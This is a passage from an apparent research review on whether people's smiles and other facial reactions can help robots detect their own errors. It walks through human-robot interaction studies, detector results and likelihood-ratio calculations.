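Reactions to correct actions seem to have been the main cause of false alarms, but Stiber and colleagues also found that the detector raised one when someone took a hand away from their face. The system recorded zeros for all 17 action units whenever it couldn't see a face clearly, so an ordinary expression looked like a sudden burst of movement when the face reappeared.

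The researchers don't say how many of these reactions were smiles. People may have smiled with relief, or with pride when the robot put the pipe in the right bin, but a raised eyebrow or a long breath out could also have moved enough muscles to trigger the detector. The finding shows that the detector confused reactions to success with reactions to error, but not that smiles caused the confusion.

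### Why the training labels made this likely

The coders gave the network two kinds of example, "error" and "no error". The "error" examples were the moments when someone was reacting to the drop, about three minutes out of 25. The "no error" examples were everything else, probably mostly footage of people showing little expression as they watched an arm move slowly.

The easiest way to separate these two sets of examples is by whether the person reacts at all. A network that learned only this would score well, because nearly all the strong reactions in its training data were to the drop. It would then treat any strong reaction as a sign of a robot error, including one to a correct placement.

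The "no error" examples included some reactions to success, though probably few, that could have taught the network to distinguish them from reactions to mistakes. Each training round used only about one in seven of the "no error" moments, so that both labels would appear equally often. Leaving out the two people who reacted whenever the robot picked something up made the shortage worse, because their reactions to normal behaviour were the kind of example the network needed.

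Facial reactions to success and error may also look alike, which would be harder to fix. If so, collecting more examples of success would help only a little. The pair of pictures suggests this, but it is only one pair, chosen to show the similarity. With only the labels "error" and "no error", researchers can't tell whether the network missed a real difference or there was none to learn. To find out, they would have to label reactions to success separately and train a detector to distinguish them from reactions to error.

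The detector trained on negotiations seems to have wrongly classified the cooks' smiles as a good sign. The pasta detector may have responded to the amount of facial movement, not to whether a smile was good or bad. That would have made it less likely to classify amusement as approval but more likely to classify approval as a complaint.

That could make a robot arm undo a correct placement by taking the pipe out of the right bin and putting it somewhere else.

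### Which muscles moved, and how severity mattered

*On Using Social Signals to Enable Flexible Error-Aware HRI* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2023) combined these recordings with recordings from two other experiments. In one, 12 people built small tables from plastic pipes that a robot arm handed to them. In the other, 33 people followed recipes using ingredients from a robot arm, which twice gave them the wrong ingredient. The collection contains more than seven and a half hours of recordings, of which about 13 minutes show people reacting to errors. People visibly reacted to roughly 80% of the errors.

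AU12 and AU6, the two movements of the usual smile, were stronger during reactions to errors than at other times. So were several others, including tightened eyelids, a raised upper lip and lip corners pulled down. Brow raising and jaw dropping, which are typical of surprise, were weaker. People's faces in these recordings looked more like smiles or grimaces than surprise, whereas Cahya and colleagues had linked their results partly to surprise.

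The increase in smiling may partly result from pooling the experiments. The teaching sessions supplied 43% of the footage of reactions but only 11% of the recordings. If people smiled more in those sessions for any reason, such as being left alone with a robot they had just "taught", smiling would appear to be linked to errors even if no error had caused it.

The pattern doesn't seem to hold for every task. AU12 and AU6 were among the movements that differed between errors and normal work in the cooking and teaching sessions, but not in the table-building sessions. People building the table had something else to look at, and many checked their instructions before reacting to a wrong pipe.

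In the cooking experiment, the robot read the recipe aloud to about half of the cooks, while the rest had only a written recipe and asked the robot for each ingredient. Both groups received the same wrong ingredients, but their reactions differed in 11 facial movements, including AU12 and AU6. A program could use these movements to identify which kind of session an error came from 92% of the time. Facial reactions therefore depended on how the robot communicated as well as on what it did wrong, though part of the difference may reflect how much people were talking.

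The severity of an error also seems to affect how people react. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, a preliminary 2020 study by Stiber and Huang, examined the reactions of seven people, whose recordings later became part of the larger collection. According to Stiber, more severe errors drew faster and more intense reactions, and these escalated over time.

That escalation contrasts with the laundry experiment, where reactions tended to fade, and with the dance teachers whose amusement seemed to wear off. These findings could all be true if amusement fades while irritation grows, but Stiber's summary doesn't say which expressions became more intense, and seven people are too few to provide strong evidence. People are most likely to find minor mistakes funny and let them pass. If the pattern holds, a detector like the one in the pasta study would also be most likely to miss those mistakes,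 because a faint or brief reaction may never reach its threshold.

### A larger network and the same confusion

With more recordings available, Stiber and colleagues replaced the small network with one that had nearly 18,000 adjustable numbers. They kept the labels "error" and "no error". They trained one version on all the experiments and another on the teaching sessions alone:

| Training data | Tested on | False alarms per trial | Errors missed |
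|---|---|---|---|
| All experiments | Teaching | 0.75 | 5.6% |
| All experiments | Cooking | 1.36 | 25.0% |
| All experiments | Table building | 1.17 | 61.1% |
| Teaching only | Teaching | 0.48 | 29.0% |
| Teaching only | Cooking | 0.96 | 45.8% |
| Teaching only | Table building | 1.90 | 44.4% |

Across all the experiments, the version with more training data missed 30.7% of errors and raised 1.10 false alarms per trial. In the teaching and cooking sessions, the extra data reduced the misses but increased the false alarms. In table building it did the reverse. The extra data didn't reduce both in any of the three tasks, as it should have if it had made the detector better at telling errors from successes.

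The false-alarm rates for different tasks aren't comparable, because the cooking and table-building sessions were much longer and gave the detector more time to raise false alarms. The detector probably missed more than the reported 61.1% of table-building errors. The 12 table builders saw two errors each, 24 in total, but 61.1% corresponds to 11 out of 18, which suggests that the percentage covers only errors to which people visibly reacted. If so, the detector caught seven of the 24.

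### Adding context, then asking

Stiber and colleagues say that facial reactions are sometimes ambiguous and don't recommend relying on them alone. Their 2023 design for the table-building robot combined them with two other sources of information. Users could say "Report error" at any time, and the robot would acknowledge the error and start a correction. The robot also used data about its own task to screen alarms from the face detector, ignoring them unless it was moving and had already carried out a certain number of commands.

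Both screening rules have limits. Ignoring alarms when the arm isn't moving should filter out reactions to things like a phone message during a pause. But it would have missed the false alarm in Stiber and colleagues' example of an ambiguous reaction, because the arm was moving away from the bin after a correct placement. The rule might also block a real alarm, because the detector took several seconds to respond and the arm could have stopped by then.

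Counting commands suited the experiment because the robot made no deliberate error until someone had asked for the same colour of pipe at least nine times. A robot outside the laboratory can make a mistake on its first command, while the person is still reacting to its novelty.

If an alarm passed both rules, the robot would ask the person whether an error had happened, and correct it only if they said yes. The robot would use the person's facial reaction to decide when to ask, and their answer to tell a smile at a well-placed pipe from a laugh at a dropped one.

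Asking people whenever the detector reacts would therefore resolve the ambiguity, provided that they answer frankly. They may not, as when the dance teacher frowned at the robot and then said "affirmative". Hayes and colleagues' robot asked after every performance, which also avoids interpreting faces but becomes tiresome over a long task. Asking only when the detector reacts to someone's face should mean fewer questions.

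If each trial contained one error, the larger network's overall results imply that about 61% of the questions would come when there had been no error, before the screening rules removed any. Being asked "Was that a mistake?" after a success is much less annoying than having the robot undo its work, though people might start to answer without thinking.

The table-building experiment didn't test any of this, because Stiber and colleagues switched off the face detector for those sessions. Participants could only report errors aloud, which took them an average of 12.4 seconds. Their faces changed about 7.6 seconds before they spoke. This earlier warning is the main advantage of watching faces, because it may let a robot stop before it drops the pipe.

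In 2025 the group reported an evaluation of a working autonomous system with 28 people. Under the plan Stiber had outlined a year earlier, the robot would combine information from people's facial movements and speech, using speech recognition and a language model to pick up remarks and sounds that might indicate an error, and would begin a correction by itself. Compared with a robot that did not use people's spontaneous reactions, the system detected errors faster, and participants rated it more highly as a teammate and preferred how it handled errors.

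These ratings don't show that the system had learned to distinguish reactions to success from reactions to error. People may have liked not having to report mistakes, and might forgive some false alarms in return. Speech should help distinguish the two kinds of reaction, since "no, the green one" is hard to mistake for praise, and words had been more useful than faces in detecting errors by the cooking and negotiating machines. A laugh without words would still be ambiguous. In a public place, more reactions would have nothing to do with the robot, as Stiber and colleagues later found with their coffee-making robot.

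In the table-building sessions, about a quarter of the errors drew no visible reaction, so a robot that relied on faces to decide when to ask about an error would have missed them.

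## A coffee robot in a public hallway

Stiber and colleagues put a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks, six hours a day, to find out whether reactions to robot errors would still be recognisable outside the laboratory. A person teaching a robot arm in a laboratory has little else to look at, while someone waiting for coffee in a hallway can chat with friends, answer a message or wander off.

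Customers ordered on a touch screen and paid on the honor system. The robot arm then turned on a capsule machine, put in a capsule and a cup, pressed the button and delivered the coffee. It spoke only to warn people whose hands came too close. No experimenter watched, and the researchers came only to restock, when nobody was using the robot. Signs and tape on the floor warned people that cameras would record anyone who crossed the tape, so the participants were people willing to be filmed approaching a robot.

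The recordings cover 39 completed orders by 49 people and last 211 minutes. For 26 of these orders the customer came alone, and for the other 13 a group of two to seven people came. The researchers left out people who approached the robot but ordered nothing, some of whom may have just been bored.

### Planned and unplanned errors

The researchers programmed four errors, which occurred at random and at most once per coffee. The robot could leave out the capsule, leave out the cup, fail to press the button, or fail to pick up the finished coffee. It then corrected the error by itself, so customers got the drink they had paid for.

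Other errors were unplanned, such as when the robot dropped a capsule on the floor or stopped responding, and the robot did not correct these. Some errors began when customers tried to help, because the robot couldn't tell that someone had done part of its job. The researchers attributed these to the robot too. Altogether, they counted 43 errors of nine types over 25 visits.

Some customers also mistook the robot's intended behavior for errors. It gripped cups tightly, pulled hard on the capsule dispenser and took two cups at once to protect people's hands from the heat. The researchers did not class these actions as errors, so any smiles at them presumably counted as smiles outside errors.

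Two coders annotated the videos and reached agreement on the annotations, but the paper does not report how often they initially agreed. They recorded whether each of 19 behaviours occurred, separately for the errors and for the rest of the visit. They also noted what triggered reactions and rated how much each spoken sentence revealed about the robot or its error.

People reacted to 42 of the 43 errors (98%), compared with about half of the error situations in the 201 videos of bartenders and other robots. The hallway figure is so high partly because the coders allowed for late reactions. People reacted an average of 18.8 seconds after the error first became visible, while the faces of people watching the arm drop pasta changed within about half a second. The standard deviation was 36.6 seconds, so a few people must have reacted very late.

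Some customers probably couldn't have reacted much sooner. A customer who doesn't see the robot forget the capsule may find out only when the cup arrives, like the one who said "hmm hot water". A detector that checks for a reaction within a few seconds of each robot action would link that customer's expression to the delivery, which the robot had made correctly.

### Smiles during errors and at other times

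The coders' results for nine of the behaviours were:

| Behaviour | During errors (% of 43 errors) | Outside errors (% of 39 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60 | 62 |
| Laughing | 35 | 33 |
| Leaning in | 47 | 41 |
| Looking away | 23 | 56 |
| Filming the robot | 7 | 44 |
| Shocked expression | 23 | 3 |
| Grimacing | 21 | 0 |
| Freezing | 14 | 0 |
| Helping the robot by hand | 44 | 0 |

Smiles and laughs were about equally common in both columns, while the last four behaviours occurred almost only during errors. Helping is a special case because people have little to help with when a robot is working correctly. It is also the easiest of the four to detect without reading faces. The coffee robot already had a camera that stopped the arm when a hand entered its workspace, but the system could not distinguish someone trying to help from someone being careless.

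The columns aren't directly comparable because the first counts errors and the second counts visits, which lasted 5.4 minutes on average, compared with 9.5 seconds for a first reaction to an error.

### How much should a smile change the estimate?

A signal's likelihood ratio is the factor by which it multiplies the odds of an error. According to *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*, doctors commonly base a positive diagnosis only on tests with a ratio of 3 or more.

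Suppose a robot considers an error exactly as likely as not, and suppose for the moment that the two columns are comparable. The percentages correspond to 26 errors and 24 visits with smiles, 15 and 13 with laughter, and 10 and 1 with a shocked expression:

| Signal | Likelihood ratio | Chance of an error afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.98 | 50% |
| Laugh | 1.05 | 51% |
| Shocked expression | 9.1 | 90% |

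By this calculation, a smile or a laugh should not change the estimated chance of an error, while a shocked face should raise it a lot. But the ratio for shocked faces depends on a single visit. If one more person had looked shocked when there was no error, the ratio would have been 4.5 and the chance of an error 82%.

The ratio for grimacing would be infinite, but 39 visits are too few to conclude that every grimace is proof of an error. If people grimaced outside errors in 7% of all such visits, the ratio would be about 3, yet a sample of this size could easily contain none of those grimaces.

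These ratios are only illustrations, because the columns cover such different lengths of time. The mismatch makes smiles look less useful than they may be. A person can't smile in more of the nine-second stretches than there are, and someone who smiled once in five minutes spent nearly all of those stretches not smiling. If smiles outside errors came at random and everyone was equally likely to smile, the chance of one in any 9.5 seconds would be

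$$1-(1-0.62)^{9.5/315}\approx 0.03$$

where 315 is roughly the number of seconds per visit left after subtracting reactions to errors. People smiled during 60% of errors, so the likelihood ratio for a smile would rise from about 1 to about 20.

The true value is probably well below 20. People tend to smile in bursts, especially among friends, but the coders recorded only whether someone smiled, so a visit with many smiles counts the same as a visit with one. The paper's percentages also imply that groups saw 23 of the 43 errors, but they made only 13 of the 39 visits. Because a smile from any group member was enough to count, this would raise the figure for errors whether or not the errors were funny.

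Even a ratio of 20 wouldn't make smiles a reliable sign of errors in a hallway, because the odds that a person there is reacting to an error are far from even. First reactions to errors took up about 3% of the recorded time. A smile would raise the chance that the person was reacting to an error from 3% to about 40%, so a robot that treated every smile as a complaint would still be wrong more often than right. A robot that treated every smile as approval would misread the smiles at 26 of the 43 errors.

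### What else people smiled at

The paper doesn't report how many smiles were reactions to the robot and how many were reactions to companions, passers-by or phones, although the coders noted what set off people's reactions. That breakdown would show how much a robot could gain by ignoring everyone who wasn't looking at it.

Novelty was another cause of smiling. People filmed the robot in 17 of the 39 visits, and some clapped or gave it a thumbs up. A person delighted to see a robot make coffee at all may already be smiling when it drops the capsule, and that smile would not be evidence of amusement at the error.

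Some people smiled when the robot did something right that it had previously got wrong. Three of the seven returning customers reacted this way, including one who leaned in, smiled and gave a thumbs up, and another who said "oh it worked this time". People also reacted this way within a single visit, when the robot spoiled the first cup of an order but not the second.

These smiles look like real approval. They also resemble the reactions that had set off false alarms in the pasta detector, but here customers could be smiling because of a previous visit. A robot with no record of the earlier failure would detect only a customer beaming as its arm picked up a capsule, which other customers had not reacted to. It might misclassify the smile as amusement at a mistake.

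### Second errors and second visits

Thirteen visits contained more than one error, and the most in any visit was four. Customers helped the robot by hand in nine of these visits. In six, they lost interest and looked at their phones, read the consent form or walked away. Their comments became more negative in seven. One customer was "just waiting for it" to pick something up and drop it, and another called the robot a little stupid.

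Jeering like this can be fun. A group that correctly predicts the robot's next mistake may well laugh harder than it did at the first one, while thinking less of the robot each time. The paper doesn't report whether smiling and laughing rose or fell from one error to the next, so we can't tell from this study whether amusement lasts.

The researchers also followed 22 errors that the robot didn't correct at once. Fourteen drew further reactions as their consequences became clear, and in nine of those cases the later reactions were more explicit. After dropping a capsule on the floor, the robot mimed putting it in the machine, closed the lid and brewed hot water. A customer who had first said "Oh no" then explained why no coffee would come out.

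This seems to conflict with the laundry experiment by Barnard and colleagues, where reactions weakened as errors were repeated. The reason may be that the errors affected people's plans differently. A sock in the wrong basket was a familiar nuisance by the fourth time and the sorting could continue, whereas each step after the dropped capsule made it clearer that the customer would get no coffee.

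Two experiments with talking robots fit this explanation. In Liu (2025), *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions*, 26 people talked with a robot that failed several times in a row, and their reactions went from confusion to visible frustration. Parreira, Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Calling for Backup*, repeated the procedure with 59 children aged eight to ten, who had to ask a robot to fetch the researcher. The robot replied three times that it didn't understand, and the children could not finish until it understood.

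Frustration rose over the three failures and became the most common emotional reaction, while amusement stayed low and fairly steady. One child looked both frustrated and amused after the third error, then repeated the command. So irritation can grow without amusement fading, and someone who smiles at a third error may be close to losing patience. The children's ratings of the robot hardly changed.

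People who returned to the coffee robot paid it less attention. Of the seven who came back, five stopped filming and three tended to leave the robot to its work. Seven people are too few to estimate a general rate, and people who choose to come back probably differ from those who don't.

Many people may use a public robot only once. In *Faulty Coffees*, Wilson, Robb and colleagues (2026) ran a coffee service with a talking robot head for five weeks in an English housing complex for people over 50. The coffee was free, but 23 of the 32 users used the service only once. Staff described the robot as a "shiny new toy", though slow service and breakdowns also put people off. Any smile detector developed in a place like this would get much of its data from first-time users, but it would then have to work on regulars, who no longer find the robot remarkable.

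### Alone and in company

Everyone who came in a group reacted to the robot's errors, while some people who came alone did not. However, this difference is based on a single error seen by one person.

Speech shows a much larger difference. People said something informative about 22 of the 23 errors that groups saw, such as what had gone wrong or why, but about only three of the 20 errors that people saw alone. Groups also talked far more about everything else:

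| Sentences | Groups | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| Total per visit | 68.6 | 3.07 |
| Offering extra information about the robot or task, per minute | 2.81 | 0.20 |
| Unrelated to the robot or task, per minute | 4.18 | 0.10 |

People in groups made 14 times as many useful remarks as people alone, and about 42 times as many irrelevant ones. A robot would hear very little from someone alone, but two-thirds of those two kinds of remark would be useful, compared with two-fifths in a group. The totals per visit match the paper's overall count of 732 sentences only if they cover just the visits with errors, so people may have talked less when everything went well.

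The paper doesn't report whether people who smiled or laughed were alone or with others. It therefore can't confirm that people outside the laboratory laugh at robot errors mostly when someone is there to share the joke, as the 201 videos suggested. Stiber and colleagues do describe one person's reaction spreading through a group, so a second person may have laughed in response to the first without seeing the capsule fall.

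Companions can also change what counts as an error. In *'Playing the robot's advocate'*, Rudaz and Licoppe studied visitors talking to a robot in a museum. When the robot behaved oddly, bystanders often made its behaviour seem sensible by describing what it was supposedly doing, within earshot of the person it was dealing with. A customer who hears that the robot took two cups because of the heat may no longer see this as a mistake. If the customer then smiles, the smile could express amusement at the robot, approval of its caution or thanks to the friend who explained it.

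### Informative and "noisy"

Stiber and colleagues call the reactions in the hallway both rich in information and "noisy", meaning that they include signals that are ambiguous or unrelated to the problem. They add that what counts as noise depends on the purpose. A thumbs up, for example, is useful to a robot learning what people like, although it doesn't help with finding errors.

People's reactions can fairly be called both rich and noisy, but the two descriptions apply mainly to different signals. Most of the evidence for richness is speech, such as someone saying that the robot has missed the coffee, which identifies the error. Nearly all of the informative speech about errors came from groups. Smiles are some of the best evidence for noise, because a person who smiles when the robot misses the coffee could be reacting to a text message.

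The researchers also could not check what the smiles meant. They emailed customers a questionnaire after each order, but few replied. The coders judged whether speech was positive or negative, but the table does not separate delighted smiles from exasperated ones.

The researchers suggest that a robot could use context by analysing the scene to find out what people might be reacting to, and by using their gaze to see what had caught their attention. It could also give more weight to a reaction that several members of a group share, and use separate models for groups and for people who are alone.

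Tracking gaze should help identify smiles aimed at phones and passers-by, but only when the camera can see the person's eyes, and phones often blocked faces in the hallway. Gaze won't help separate amusement from approval, because someone who laughs at a dropped capsule and someone who smiles at a well-placed one are both looking at the robot. Giving more weight to shared reactions is riskier. If laughter spreads from person to person, five people laughing may be no better evidence of an error than one, and laughter at an unrelated joke would also get extra weight.

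A robot's own records seem more promising for separating amusement from approval. If they show that the robot failed to pick up a capsule last time and has now succeeded, it can reasonably interpret a smile as relief or approval. It would have to recognise the customer and detect its own earlier failure, but it needs people's faces to learn about the failures it doesn't detect.

Recognising customers is also hard. *RoboCafé in the Open* (Pineda, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026) describes a later coffee robot at the same university, which took 148 orders from 108 customers over 12 days. The robot identified returning customers by the email address they typed in, but this was so unreliable that the researchers had to use video to work out who had come back.

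That robot also used people's facial expressions in conversation. Software assigned one of seven expressions to the largest face in view and passed the label to the language model that wrote the robot's replies. That face might belong to a companion or a passer-by rather than the customer. The robot counted the people in front of it but didn't adjust its behavior to the number, so it could have replied to a worried customer based on a friend's grin.

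Asking people directly has worked better, at least in a laboratory. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2025) describes a test of an autonomous system with 28 people, half of whom used a version that relied only on spoken error reports. When a person's face or remark suggested an error, the full system checked whether the robot's arm had moved in the past three seconds. If it had, the robot paused and asked something like "Is everything going according to plan?" If the person replied that all was well, the system temporarily made its face detector less sensitive.

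The full system caught every error that participants reported seeing. It detected about 23% of these errors from participants' faces in an assembly task and 46% in a packing task, and the rest from speech. Participants liked being asked even when nothing was wrong, though the paper doesn't report how often that happened.

This system would work less well in the hallway. An arm making coffee moves for much of the order, so the three-second check would let through many smiles at friends and phones. In a group, the person who answers the robot's question might not be the one who smiled or the one who ordered the coffee.

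## A recipe robot whose users marked its mistakes themselves

Few of the hallway customers answered the questionnaire about their visit, so nobody knows which smiles came from people who thought the robot had just made a mistake. In the study by Janssens and colleagues, participants had to judge everything the robot said before the conversation could continue.

### Good or bad, about 65 times each

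Forty people each had six conversations with a Furhat, the same kind of robot head as in the cooking task. The robot explained a recipe and occasionally asked a question to keep the person engaged. The researchers told participants they were talking to six different systems, but all 240 conversations followed fixed scripts.

*When the Cook Makes a Mistake* (Lismont, Labat and colleagues, 2023) describes scripts that each contained four mistakes by the robot: an interruption, too much information, too little information, and an irrelevant comment. After each of the participant's replies, a hidden operator made a game controller vibrate. The participant then marked the robot's last turn as good or bad, and the operator started the next turn.

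The recordings, called the REPAIR-Corpus, contain about 2,600 exchanges, each consisting of one robot utterance and the reply to it. Users marked about 707 of the exchanges (27.2%) as mistakes. The scripts contained 960 mistakes, four in each of the 240 conversations. If each mistake took up one exchange, users left at least 253 of them, about a quarter, unmarked.

The real number is probably higher, because users may also have marked utterances that the researchers considered fine. A detector trained on the script would therefore have had to find signs of displeasure in many people who had no complaint. After its mistakes, the robot apologised, explained itself or promised to do better, which participants often found unnatural.

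Lismont and colleagues report that participants found too much information the least annoying mistake, so it may account for many of the mistakes that users let pass. Neither team reports the marks for each kind of mistake. Because users had only two options, a "good" mark could mean anything from delight to not minding.

### Picking out three seconds

Janssens and colleagues wanted a program that could predict these marks from the user's face. Most of each recording showed little movement, so the program first looked for the moments when the face moved most. Tracking software located 468 points on the face, and the program calculated how far they had moved since the previous frame:

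$$m_t=\sum_{k=1}^{468}\lVert p_{k,t}-p_{k,t-1}\rVert^2$$

Here $p_{k,t}$ is the position of point $k$ in frame $t$. The program chose the three frames with the highest totals, at least a second apart, and kept one second of video around each.

The researchers checked this method on 20 exchanges in which they had marked 49 important moments by hand. It found 30 of those moments, while two other methods found 24 and 17.

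Movement is a rough guide to what someone thinks. Nodding and speaking also move the points, and every exchange included the user's reply, so some of the chosen seconds probably just show people talking. A smile moves the points while it forms and fades, but hardly at all while the person holds it.

The researchers then converted each frame into a list of numbers, trying two networks trained to classify images and a face model that describes an expression with 52 values, somewhat like action units. An LSTM, a recurrent network that reads frames in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones, combined these numbers into a single score for how likely a mistake was.

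None of the versions did better than guessing, and the best had an AUC of 0.48. It quickly memorized the training examples, but its predictions for new people did not improve.

That version treated each of the three moments as a separate example. If each moment kept the label of its exchange, someone who frowned in one moment and talked normally in the other two would have supplied three examples of a "mistake" face, two of them misleading.

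The test set was also small, with about 260 exchanges from only about four people, because the researchers kept all of each person's exchanges together. Even if every exchange were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.40 to 0.56. There could still be a weak signal, such as the 0.55 estimated for smiles in the negotiation task. But given this result, the program is unlikely to do as well as the head-and-shoulders detector, for which Janssens and colleagues cite an AUC of up to 0.66. The cooking and negotiation detectors had also beaten chance from visual signals alone.

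### Clips of obvious confusion

To check whether the fault lay with the program or the faces, the researchers collected 139 clips of up to four seconds from Tenor, an online library of short animated clips. About 70% showed someone plainly confused, and the rest showed neutral faces. The same kind of network reached an AUC of 0.78 when trained and tested on these clips.

This is decent evidence that the network could learn an obvious expression, but the figure is imprecise. A fifth of 139 clips is only about 28, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.60 to 0.96. The network classified 69.7% of the clips correctly, no better than labelling every clip confused. It ranked confused faces above neutral ones fairly well but set the cutoff between them poorly.

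The comparison also did not test the step that had missed 19 of the 49 important moments, because the Tenor clips were short enough for the network to use whole. The network only had to distinguish confused faces from neutral ones, so the comparison does not show whether the program could interpret a grin.

### Seventeen people watch without sound

Janssens and colleagues then gave the task to people. Seventeen raters unfamiliar with the study watched the same 20 exchanges in full. They could see the user's upper body but couldn't hear the user or the robot. They judged whether the robot had made a mistake, and could use any sign of confusion or of a conversation going off course. Users had marked mistakes in six of the 20 exchanges.

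On average, the raters judged 56% of the exchanges correctly. Their scores ranged from 35% to 70%, and answering "No mistake" all 20 times would also have scored 70%. The raters agreed with one another about as often as chance would produce, with a kappa of −0.012 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement). Two raters picked at random would have given the same answer for about half of the clips.

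The raters answered "Mistake" for 50% of the exchanges that users had marked and for 41% of the rest. By the earlier calculation, that answer multiplies the odds of a mistake by only about 1.2. In this sample, it raises the chance of a mistake from 30% to about 34%.

Janssens and colleagues conclude that people often judge a robot's words to be wrong without showing it noticeably. The score rests on only six marked exchanges, so a different six could have changed it considerably. Still, for more than half of the six, most raters judged wrongly, so the conclusion holds for at least some of the users. Cao and colleagues, who prepared recorded conversations for an error-detection contest, also note that users did not react to every error.

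A difference in method may explain why Stiber and colleagues found reactions to all but one of the coffee robot's 43 errors. Their coders could see and hear each error, and then looked for a reaction. The 17 raters had to infer the error from the person's behavior, as a robot would. Someone who knows that the robot has just talked nonsense may see doubt in a face where others would not.

The raters also wrongly suspected a mistake in 41% of the unmarked exchanges, presumably because the users' faces or bodies showed some reaction. The unmarked clips on which raters agreed most tended to show neutral faces. Some users may have kept a straight face when the robot made a mistake, while others looked puzzled, thoughtful or amused at utterances they then marked as good. A robot that interpreted a calm face as approval and an expressive one as a complaint would therefore often be wrong.

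### What the corpus could show about smiles

Janssens and colleagues don't mention smiles, laughter or amusement. They looked for confusion, because earlier work had found it the most reliable sign of a miscommunication. Neither their description of the corpus nor the one by Lismont and colleagues mentions labels for amusement. According to these two accounts, the team collected video, the good and bad marks, questionnaires, and participants' explanations, after each conversation, of why they had marked a turn as bad. Some participants may have explained that a remark was funny, but neither account quotes any of the explanations.

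One version of the detector had information about smiles, since the face model's 52 values include one for each side of a smile, but it also did no better than chance. This is only weak evidence that smiles were uninformative, because a network that memorises its training examples can miss a simple pattern.

A much more direct test would be to run smile-detecting software on all 2,600 recorded exchanges and compare how often people smiled in those marked good and those marked bad. If they smiled in about 30% of both, the difference between the two rates would have a 95% margin of error of about four percentage points, or somewhat more because the exchanges came from only 40 people. No other study described so far has paired so many of the users' own verdicts with video of their faces.

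Even then, the timing would need care. A person who smiles at the robot's apology is still reacting to the earlier mistake, but the smile would fall in the next exchange, which the person may well have marked as good.

### Did the button replace the face?

Janssens and colleagues ask whether people were less expressive because the robot never responded to their expressions, or because they could complain with the button instead.

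People still react when they have another way to give a verdict, though. The dance teachers knew the robot would ask for their verdict, but they still frowned, smiled and shook their heads while it moved.

In *REACT* (Candon, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024), 72 people played six games of Space Invaders alongside a NAO robot and rated its play on a keyboard as they went. In the third and fourth games, the robot began to cross to the player's side of the screen to help. Players' faces were more active during these visits than during its visits in the last two games, so their facial reactions still varied when they had keys to press. But the study had no group without rating keys, and players' faces might have moved even more without them. The researchers also added up all the facial action units, which mixes smiles with frowns.

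*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a larger collection of the same kind. Researchers recorded the faces of 498 people who were training a computer program with keypresses, and built a model to predict the keypresses from the faces. The design depends on faces remaining informative when people have a key to press. Testing this would require repeating the recipe conversations and giving half of the users no button until the end.

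Repetition may have mattered as much as the button. Each person heard 24 scripted mistakes over six conversations, and Janssens and colleagues say people probably came to expect them. Candon and colleagues filmed 40 people while a small robot photographed them six times, telling jokes or asking for a smile before each picture. Their faces became slightly less expressive over the session, though more expressive as each photograph approached. If the recipe robot's users also became less expressive, their reactions should be easier to read in the first conversations than in the last, but Janssens and colleagues don't compare the two.

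### Mistakes that cost nothing

Nobody had to cook anything, so a missing instruction did no harm. People might show more when a mistake gets in their way.

An older experiment points in this direction. Barkhuysen, Krahmer and Swerts, in *Audiovisual Perception of Communication Problems*, filmed nine people who phoned an automatic timetable service to ask about train journeys. The service misunderstood about a third of what they said, and a caller who let a misheard station pass would get advice for the wrong trip. The researchers then showed clips of the callers to 66 students, who had to decide whether each one came from a moment when something had gone wrong:

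| What the raters saw | Said "problem" when there was one | Said "problem" when there was none | Factor by which this changes the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe robot: a whole exchange, no sound | 50% | 41% | 1.2 |
| Timetable: caller listening in silence | 75% | 26% | 2.9 |
| Timetable: caller saying "no" | 52% | 41% | 1.3 |
| Timetable: caller naming a station | 73% | 39% | 1.9 |

When callers listened silently as the service repeated their destination, the students could usually tell from the callers' faces whether it had misheard. So people, at least, can detect a conversational mistake from someone else's face.

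The studies differed in other ways besides the stakes. Barkhuysen and colleagues began each set of clips with one showing the same caller when nothing was going wrong, so the students knew what that person normally looked like. The clips also covered only the seconds in which the caller heard the right or wrong station, while the recipe raters had to find the revealing moment in a whole exchange. And the researchers had told callers to keep facing the camera, on the pretext that this would help develop a video-phone.

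In the pasta experiment, 21 of the 23 participants visibly reacted when the robot arm dropped the box, even though they lost nothing. This suggests that people don't need something at stake to react. The kind of mistake may matter more than its consequences, since a falling box is sudden and easy to see, whereas a robot that says too much about brownies goes wrong gradually.

Barkhuysen and colleagues noticed informally that callers kept a neutral face when the service had recognized their words correctly, and moved, laughed or frowned when it hadn't. In a later analysis of this research, *Problem Detection in Human-Machine Interactions based on Facial Expressions of Users* (2005), faces were livelier in more problematic situations. Laughter was probably a good sign of an error here because a correct confirmation gave callers little reason to smile. A robot that chats about soup gives people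 other reasons to smile, so the same laugh would be harder to interpret.

Students also misread some of the callers. In three of the 18 clips with a misheard station, the caller's face stayed neutral and most students missed the mistake. When one caller frowned at a correct confirmation, 80% of the students thought the confirmation was wrong.

### Taking away the sound

Janssens and colleagues muted the clips so that raters would have the same information as the detector and would judge the user's reaction rather than the robot's words. The result therefore covers only faces and bodies, and leaves out spoken reactions such as "What do you mean?", which a user may have given while looking calm.

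In the cooking and negotiation tasks, people's words had helped a detector more than their faces had. But even when the students could hear callers say "no", they did about as badly as the recipe raters did with silent video. They did better when callers named a station, perhaps because a single "no" is so short. Callers correcting a misheard station also tended to pronounce its name with exaggerated care, which Barkhuysen and colleagues thought was the clearest clue.

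The recipe users' replies may have been more informative than a simple "no". Raters could have heard these replies if only the robot's voice had been removed, though a reply often reveals what the other speaker has just said. They could also have heard laughs, which can look like broad smiles on muted video.

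## Bystanders' faces and the ERR@HRI contests

The recipe robot's users judged its mistakes themselves, which meant interrupting the conversation after every exchange. Most detectors learn from labels that are easier to collect. Some come from the video a person was watching, and others from annotators who reviewed the recordings later. Several research groups have shared collections of labeled recordings so that others can train and compare detectors. A detector trained on one of these collections can learn only the distinctions in its labels.

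### Watching robots fail on a screen

For *Why the face?*, 30 people in a laboratory each watched 30 short videos. Ten showed robots failing, such as one that fell over while playing soccer, ten showed people failing, and ten showed nothing going wrong. The researchers adapted their method from *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI* (2023), for which people had watched similar videos online in front of their own webcams.

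These viewers were bystanders who had given the robots no task, so a smile could hardly mean that a robot had done what they wanted. They could still find a fall funny or painful to watch.

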